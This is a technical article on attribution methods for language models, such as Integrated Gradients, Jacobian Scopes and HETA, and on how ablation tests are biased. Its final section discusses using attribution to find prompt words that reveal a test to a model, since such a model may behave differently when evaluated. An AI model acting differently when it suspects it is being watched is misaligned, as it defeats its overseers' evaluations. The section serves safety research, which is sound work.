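$$2x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_1 + 2x_2 - 0.5$$

Both give the label "positive" if at least one of the words is present and "negative" if neither is. They agree on all four possible versions of the text, yet rank the words in opposite orders. Comparing labels tests whether an explanation predicts how removing words changes the final answer. Testing the sizes and order of the attributions requires comparing probabilities or the attributions themselves.

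### The screening step

Liu, Yu and colleagues don't rely on a small model without checking it. Before using one for a task, they take texts on which both models give the same answer and measure the fidelity of the small model's explanation and of GPT-4o's own. For each text $i$ they calculate

$$d_i = q_{\text{small}}(x_i) - 0.9\, q_{\text{GPT-4o}}(x_i)$$

where $q$ is the fidelity. A positive average means that the small model's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of GPT-4o's. After each text, they compute a 99% confidence interval for the average. The small model passes if the whole interval is above zero and fails if it is below zero. If neither happens within 50 texts, it fails.

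Checking the 99% interval after every text makes a false pass more likely than checking it once, because there are more chances to stop on a result that is high by luck. This did little harm in the experiments. Across tasks and target models, 98.9% of the small models that passed reached the required average fidelity. The test also rejected some suitable models, but at least one small model passed for each target model.

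A second check compares the small model's answer with GPT-4o's on each new text. If the answers differ, the small model's explanation isn't used and GPT-4o is queried 1,000 times instead. In the chemistry results, leaving out the questions on which the two models disagreed raised the 7-billion-parameter model's fidelity from 58.6% to 73.4%. The extra queries reduce the savings. With LIME, the average cost of explaining GPT-4o fell by a factor of 8.7 on film reviews but only 3.4 on the multiple-choice questions that include chemistry.

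This check is necessary but can't detect the problem in the "Hong Kong" example, where the networks always give the same answer to the full text. The check before the task can, because it compares behaviour on texts with words removed. But it measures an average over a task, so an individual explanation can still be wrong when both networks give the same answer. Neither check covers gradient methods, for which agreement on shortened texts is not enough.

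The researchers also tested whether borrowed attributions are useful. They removed examples from GPT-4o's prompts, starting with the least important, as long as its performance stayed above 90% of the original level. Across eight tasks, they could remove an average of 60.5% of the examples using GPT-4o's own attributions, 55.4% using borrowed ones and 45.9% in random order. Borrowed attributions provided about two thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's own attributions did. In another test, they added misleading examples to prompts and then removed every example with a negative attribution. GPT-4o's accuracy on film reviews recovered to 94.2% with its own attributions and 94.0% with borrowed ones, compared with 87.1% after random removal. Small errors in individual attributions rarely matter for decisions like these, which only require separating helpful examples from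 useless or harmful ones.

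## How well do Integrated Gradients work on current language models?

LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model only with shortened versions of a text. Integrated Gradients (IG) uses the model's gradients at points between a baseline and the text, and these points don't correspond to any actual text. Tests from 2026 suggest that this seriously harms IG's attributions on some language models but has little effect on others. Training with a mask token gives IG a more meaningful baseline, but the tests that compare attribution methods also have problems.

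### Points between words

The point halfway between an image and a black baseline is a darker version of the same image, but a word has no halfway version because the vocabulary is a finite list of tokens with one embedding each. An ordinary language model is therefore never trained on half of the embedding of "hate", and its training doesn't determine how it should respond to the shrunken embeddings on the path from a zero baseline.

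The baseline is also hard to interpret. A zero vector is just another point in embedding space, and nothing in ordinary training makes it represent the absence of a word. Padding tokens, which fill short texts up to a common length, have the same problem even though they seem more natural, because models usually ignore them during training and so don't learn what their embedding should mean. If a sequence of zero vectors gives the word "liberal" a logit of 4, completeness makes the attributions sum to the actual logit minus 4, which is probably not a useful quantity to explain.

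Normalisation causes a further difficulty near zero. Many current transformers normalise each embedding before the first attention module. A version for a single number is

$$N(z) = \frac{z}{\sqrt{z^2 + \epsilon}}$$

where the small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$, the output rises from 0 to almost exactly 1 as $z$ goes from 0 to 1, but it has already reached 0.95 at $z = 0.01$. The derivative is 316 at the baseline and 0.00001 at the input. A sum over 20 evenly spaced points, starting at 0.05, gives an attribution of 0.005 instead of 1. In a real model, the position of the steep part depends on how large the embeddings are compared with $\epsilon$, and information can also bypass the normalisation. Still, a few evenly spaced points can easily miss a large part of the effect.

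### Discretised and sequential paths

Two earlier variants of IG try to keep the path closer to real text. In 2021, Sanyal and Ren proposed Discretized Integrated Gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path whose points lie close to the embeddings of real words. For each word, it looks for intermediate words that lead step by step towards the baseline, then adjusts the points so that no dimension moves away from the baseline. But all the words change at once, so their combination is rarely a sensible sentence, and the path still has to end at a baseline.

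Sequential Integrated Gradients, from 2023, moves one word at a time and leaves the others as they are, so most of the text stays intact. For word $t$, completeness now applies to that word's path alone, and the attributions of its dimensions sum to

$$F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_t = x_t')$$

This is occlusion with the baseline embedding as the replacement. If only one number per word is needed, replacing the word directly gives the same result with one extra run of the model. The method also shares occlusion's weakness with redundant words such as "awful" and "dreadful".

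### Too much weight on early tokens

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) studied IG's straight-line path in LLaMA-3.2, a family of small open language models. In one example, the model predicts that a person is "liberal", and the gradient at the actual text points to the word "Columbia". IG with a zero baseline gave so much weight to the beginning of the text that "Columbia" no longer stood out.

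The likely reason is that the gradients near the baseline were so large that they dominated the average along the path. When the embeddings had about 1 per cent of their full size, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, falling roughly exponentially with position. Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention heads to give the first tokens a large share of attention regardless of their content. Farther along the path, the largest gradients were often those for function words such as "and".

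This finding concerns a version of IG in which Liu and colleagues take the length of the vector formed by the attributions of an embedding's dimensions, instead of their sum. If two dimensions have attributions of 3 and −3, their sum is 0, but the length is 4.2. The resulting scores have no sign and don't add up to the change in the logit. Normalisation makes the choice important. Unless an embedding is very close to zero, making it longer leaves its normalised version almost unchanged. The contributions that pass through this step therefore nearly cancel when summed over the dimensions, but count fully towards the length. Ordinary IG scores might show a weaker preference for early tokens.

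As an alternative, Liu and colleagues propose three scores that need only one backward pass. Let $y$ be the final vector from which the model computes its logits, and let $J_t = \partial y / \partial x_t$ be the matrix of derivatives with respect to the embedding of token $t$. For a chosen direction $v$, the influence of the token is

$$\lVert v^\top J_t \rVert$$

To first order, this is the largest change in $y$ along $v$ that a small change of the embedding can cause, per unit of that change. The scores differ in their choice of $v$:

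- **Semantic Scope** uses the weights that turn $y$ into the logit of a chosen word. The result is the length of that logit's gradient, which is ordinary saliency.
- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change of $y$ alters the whole distribution over next words the most. With $W$ for the matrix that produces the logits and $p$ for the predicted probabilities, this is the leading eigenvector of $W^\top(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top)W$.
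- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of $y$ itself. Making $y$ longer without turning it multiplies all logits by the same factor, which makes the prediction more confident.

Fisher Scope is meant for cases such as translation, where several next words may be equally good and explaining only one of them would be arbitrary. The usual measure of change in the next-word distribution, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, has its minimum of zero at the actual text, so its gradient there is zero. Fisher Scope therefore uses the matrix above, which describes the divergence's curvature.

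Liu and colleagues ran their ablation test on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a dataset in which predicting the last word requires the wider context. They replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and combined the changes in the log-probability of the correct word into a score, where more negative is better.

| Model | Random | IG | Gradient × Input | Semantic Scope | Fisher Scope |
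|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.41 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.81 |

IG did badly on LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B. On both Qwen models, it matched Gradient × Input and did slightly better than plain saliency. Liu and colleagues conclude that IG performs poorly on language models, but their table supports this only for some of the models. They used just 20 points along the path, from 0.05 to 1, which skip the region with the largest gradients. Some of IG's poor performance may therefore come from an inaccurate sum rather than from the path itself.

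Fisher Scope has a modest lead over Gradient × Input on all six models, and Semantic Scope has one on four. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on German–English translation and compared the best Scope with the better of IG and Gradient × Input for each model and dataset. The Scope did significantly better in 10 of the 12 comparisons, IG did better in one (translation with Gemma-3 4B), and the result of the other was unclear.

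### Flat paths

IG can also return nothing at all. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, illustrate this with the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

The baseline is $(-1, -1)$ and the input is $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line between them, the expression inside the ReLU rises from −4 to −2. It never becomes positive, so the gradient is zero everywhere on the line and both inputs get an attribution of zero. Yet the inputs can affect the output, since $f(2.1, 0) = 0.1$.

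This example doesn't convincingly show that IG fails. The output is 0 at both ends of the line, so there is no difference to divide among the inputs, and zero is the correct value for what IG measures. The output would change at $(2.1, 0)$, but that is a different input. Pramanik and colleagues' remedy wouldn't help here either. It relies partly on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and a function that is zero throughout a neighbourhood has zero second derivatives there.

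A small change to the example shows a real problem. Suppose the function is $f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 1)$. The two inputs stay equal along the line from the baseline, so the expression inside the ReLU is always −0.5, and IG again gives zero to both. But setting $x_2$ to 0 would raise the output to 0.5, so $x_2$ is suppressing the output. IG misses this because it increases both inputs together, while occlusion gives $x_2$ a score of −0.5. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people appear to suppress the features for declining to answer in this way.

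HETA combines three quantities for each token $i$:

$$R_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma D_i)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows from the token to the prediction through the attention modules. $S_i$ is the size of the second derivatives that involve the token's embedding. $D_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token, so it is a form of occlusion. Pramanik and colleagues set both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, to 0.5. In the suppression example, only $D_i$ could reveal the effect of $x_2$, because the function is flat around $(1, 1)$. None of the three quantities can be negative, so HETA doesn't show whether a token counts for or against a prediction.

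Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods. One test used LongRA, a dataset of related words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" with distracting sentences between them. The scores below measure how much the prediction changes when the test removes parts of each word's embedding in proportion to its attribution. Higher scores are better.

| Method | GPT-J 6B | Phi-3 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
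|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.87 | 1.95 | 0.13 |
| Peering (compares internal vectors) | 2.05 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| ReAgent (needs no gradients) | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.55 |
| HETA | 10.3 | 10.8 | 9.9 |

Pramanik and colleagues describe ReAgent as the consistent runner-up, but across their three datasets and two measures, IG beat it in five of six comparisons on each of the two smaller models, GPT-J and Phi-3. On Llama 3.1, the largest, IG was ahead in only one. IG's results again depend on the model, and its collapse on Llama 3.1 needs explaining. IG's identical score of 0.13 on all three datasets is also surprising, because the datasets are quite different.

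A second test used 2,000 texts, each with a story excerpt, a science passage and a question about the science passage. Only the science passage contains the answer, so a good method should give it more attribution than the story. IG's score was negative on all four models tested, so it favoured the story. HETA's scores were between 4.25 and 5.10. The score is defined as the difference between two shares of a total of one, so it can't exceed 1 for a method without negative attributions. The published values must be on some other scale, and only their signs and order are safe to interpret.

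The story always comes first in these texts. If IG gives too much weight to early tokens, as Liu and colleagues found, it will favour the story regardless of its content. The test may have detected the same bias again. A method that simply gave more weight to later tokens would also do well on it. Repeating the test with the two passages swapped would separate the effect of position from that of content.

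### Baselines that the model has learned

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies IG to Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, using the embedding of a mask token as the baseline instead of zero. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with this mask token, and the model learns to restore the originals rather than predict the next token. The mask embedding therefore comes to mean "no information at this position", which makes it a meaningful baseline.

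The model was trained on states like the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token, but not on the points between them, although the paper describes the whole path as made of states seen in training. The training texts contain masked tokens and intact ones, but no token that is 40 per cent "leaves" and 60 per cent mask. Using the mask therefore solves the problem of what the baseline means, but the path still contains blended words.

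Even the baseline can be unusual in training if the prompt is long. Steerling processes text in blocks, and training draws a separate masking rate for each block, uniformly between 0 and 1. A single block has a 10% chance of a rate above 0.9, but the chance that all ten rates in a ten-block prompt exceed 0.9 is $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. Training therefore includes many individual masked tokens but very few long prompts that are entirely masked. IG starts from such a prompt if all tokens move together.

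IG also may not compute what Steerling's attributions are meant to measure. The paper defines a token's attribution as the change in the logit when the mask replaces that token. The published formula gives the path of one token but doesn't specify whether the others move with it. If they stay in place, IG is sequential and gives the same value as masking the token directly. If they move together, the two values can differ, as IG and occlusion do on "awful" and "dreadful". A familiar baseline makes the effect of masking meaningful, but it doesn't ensure that IG equals that effect.

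In *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, Aswal and Hudelot (2026) apply IG to another diffusion model, the 355-million-parameter DiffuGPT-M. A diffusion model writes its answer by filling in masked positions over many steps, so a prompt word's influence can change from step to step. The score at a given step is the log-probability of the answer tokens chosen so far. Keeping those tokens fixed, they run the model once with the prompt and once with every prompt token masked. IG then follows the straight line between the two runs' internal vectors at a chosen layer.

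By completeness, the attributions of all positions sum to the prompt's effect on the score. They are harder to read as attributions to words, partly because the positions include those of the answer. The answer's internal vectors also change when the prompt appears, so the prompt's positions account for only part of the total. Attention has also already mixed the tokens by the time the vectors leave the first layer, so a high attribution for the position of "channel" may partly reflect information from the words around it.

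Aswal and Hudelot used IG on puzzles that require chaining invented facts, such as "Every yerpus is a zumpus", to choose between two answers. They computed attributions for the correct answer and the wrong one, then subtracted one from the other. Because IG satisfies the linearity axiom, the result is a valid IG attribution for the difference between the two scores. Support for the correct answer was concentrated on the facts in the right chain, well above the level expected by chance. It was just as concentrated in the 69 puzzles the model got wrong as in the 286 it got right.

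Aswal and Hudelot conclude that the model finds the right facts and then fails to use them properly. But the same result would appear if the attributions didn't capture whatever distinguishes a wrong answer from a right one. They treat their findings as hypotheses that need interventions to confirm them.

The numerical accuracy of the three task analyses is also uncertain, because they used only 12 points along the line. Completeness was checked on a single run of the model with up to 1,000 points, where the error was at most 0.8 per cent of the difference to be explained.

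### How should a test remove words?

Without known answers, these comparisons rest mostly on ablation tests, whose verdict can depend on what replaces a removed word. Liu and colleagues ran their test a second time with padding tokens in place of zero vectors. On the LLaMA and Qwen models, the Scopes kept their advantage. On Gemma-3, the results changed completely:

| Method | Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA: zeros | Gemma-3 1B, LAMBADA: padding | Gemma-3 4B, translation: zeros | Gemma-3 4B, translation: padding |
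|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.42 | −0.63 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| IG | −0.69 | −0.81 | −1.34 | −0.42 |
| Gradient × Input | −1.56 | −0.80 | −1.17 | −0.43 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.67 | −0.80 | −1.20 | −0.46 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.66 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.48 |

With padding as the replacement, IG no longer does poorly on the 1B model or best on the 4B model, and Temperature Scope goes from the worst of the four attribution methods on translation to the best. The two tests use the same attributions and differ only in the replacement, so at least one of the rankings reflects how Gemma responds to unusual embeddings more than which words it relied on.

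Neither replacement is obviously right. Zero vectors match IG's baseline, which might give it an advantage, although IG lost most of the comparisons that used zeros. On the 1B model, padding at random positions lowers the score more than zeros do, so the padding tokens may themselves be disturbing the prediction. Each method therefore needs to be compared with random removal under the same conditions. Gradient × Input lowered the 1B model's score by 1.14 more than random removal did when zeros were used, but by only 0.17 more with padding.

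For a model such as Steerling, the mask token is a natural replacement because the model has learned to process it. Users of an ordinary model can at least try several replacements and trust a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

### How much of the input remains?

A test is also biased if it leaves more of the input in place for one method than for another. Liu and colleagues avoid this by removing the same percentage of tokens for every method. The tests that Pramanik and colleagues used on LongRA don't fix the amount removed, because they are "soft". A soft test randomly sets some entries of every embedding to zero instead of removing whole words, and the attributions determine how many entries are zeroed.

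Suppose two methods score the same three words as follows:

| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Method B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Methods A and B rank the words in the same order and give them scores in the same proportions. But a soft comprehensiveness test, which removes what a method scores as important, removes 60 per cent of the input for A and only 20 per cent for B, so the prediction will usually change more for A. A soft sufficiency test, which keeps what a method scores as important, keeps 60 per cent for A and 20 per cent for B, so the prediction will usually change less for A. Method A therefore scores better on both tests without having identified the important words any better.

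Rescaling the scores to a maximum of 1 would make these two methods equal, but it doesn't remove the bias in general. If one method gives nearly every word a score close to the maximum and another gives a high score to only one word, a sufficiency test still retains far more of the text for the first. A fair comparison has to adjust the scores until both methods retain the same amount of text, or show how the results change with that amount.

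HETA's lead on LongRA is more than fourfold for every model in the table, but it can't be interpreted without this information. Such a lead can come from finding better words or from a different distribution of scores. HETA also contains an occlusion term, which gives it some of occlusion's built-in advantage in ablation tests.

### Influence through generated tokens

Current language models often write several steps of reasoning before they answer. Most attribution methods relate each generated token directly to the prompt, but a prompt word can also influence the answer through the reasoning. If the model has already written "so the total is 42", it can answer "42" by copying, and the numbers in the prompt may have little direct influence on that token.

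*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* follows these indirect routes. The method divides each generated token's attribution among the prompt tokens and all earlier generated tokens, in non-negative shares that sum to one. To calculate a prompt word's influence on the answer, it multiplies the shares along each path between them and adds the products.

For example, suppose the answer gets 20 per cent of its attribution from prompt word A, 10 per cent from prompt word B and 70 per cent from an intermediate token. That token in turn gets 10 per cent from A and 90 per cent from B. The totals are

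$$A: 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.27, \qquad B: 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.73$$

Direct attribution ranks A above B, but tracing the complete paths reverses the order. The paper reports that tracing the paths improved faithfulness across several models, with average gains of up to 40 per cent.

The method needs an attribution for every generated token, which IG could supply. But the shares can't be negative, so the graph doesn't show whether a word supports or opposes an answer. Errors also multiply along the paths. If IG gives the first tokens of the prompt too much weight at every step, that excess weight will carry through to the answer.

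The same indirect influence affects the diffusion experiments. Aswal and Hudelot mask the prompt but keep the answer tokens chosen so far. Late in the process, those tokens may already reflect much of the prompt's influence, and the attributions capture only what the prompt adds beyond them.

### Finding the words that reveal a test

Researchers have recently used IG to search for prompt words linked to evaluation awareness, a language model's recognition that it is being tested. Safety researchers care about this because a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. The score that IG explains can be, for example, the output of a small classifier that detects evaluation awareness in the model's internal vectors.

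With a zero baseline, the attributions sum to the difference between the prompt's score and the score of a sequence of zero vectors. Nobody knows what the second score should be. Suppose the classifier gives 0.9 for a prompt that mentions a benchmark, 0.2 for the same prompt without the mention, and 0.8 for the zero vectors. Mentioning the benchmark raises the score by 0.7, but the IG attributions sum to only 0.1. The most suspicious word could get a small attribution, or a large one offset by negative attributions on other words.

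Position is a second source of doubt, because IG with a zero baseline may assign too much weight to the beginning of a prompt regardless of what is written there. Instructions that give away a test often appear in that position. Moving the same instruction later in the prompt would show whether its attribution depends on its content.

A neutral version of the prompt, such as one with "benchmark" replaced by "project", would be a better baseline. Both ends of the path are then real texts, and the attributions explain why the model reacts more strongly to one than to the other. Words that are the same in both versions receive zero attribution because their embeddings don't change along the path. If only one word differs, it receives the whole difference in output, which can be measured with two runs of the model. IG is useful when several words differ and their joint effect has to be divided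 among them.
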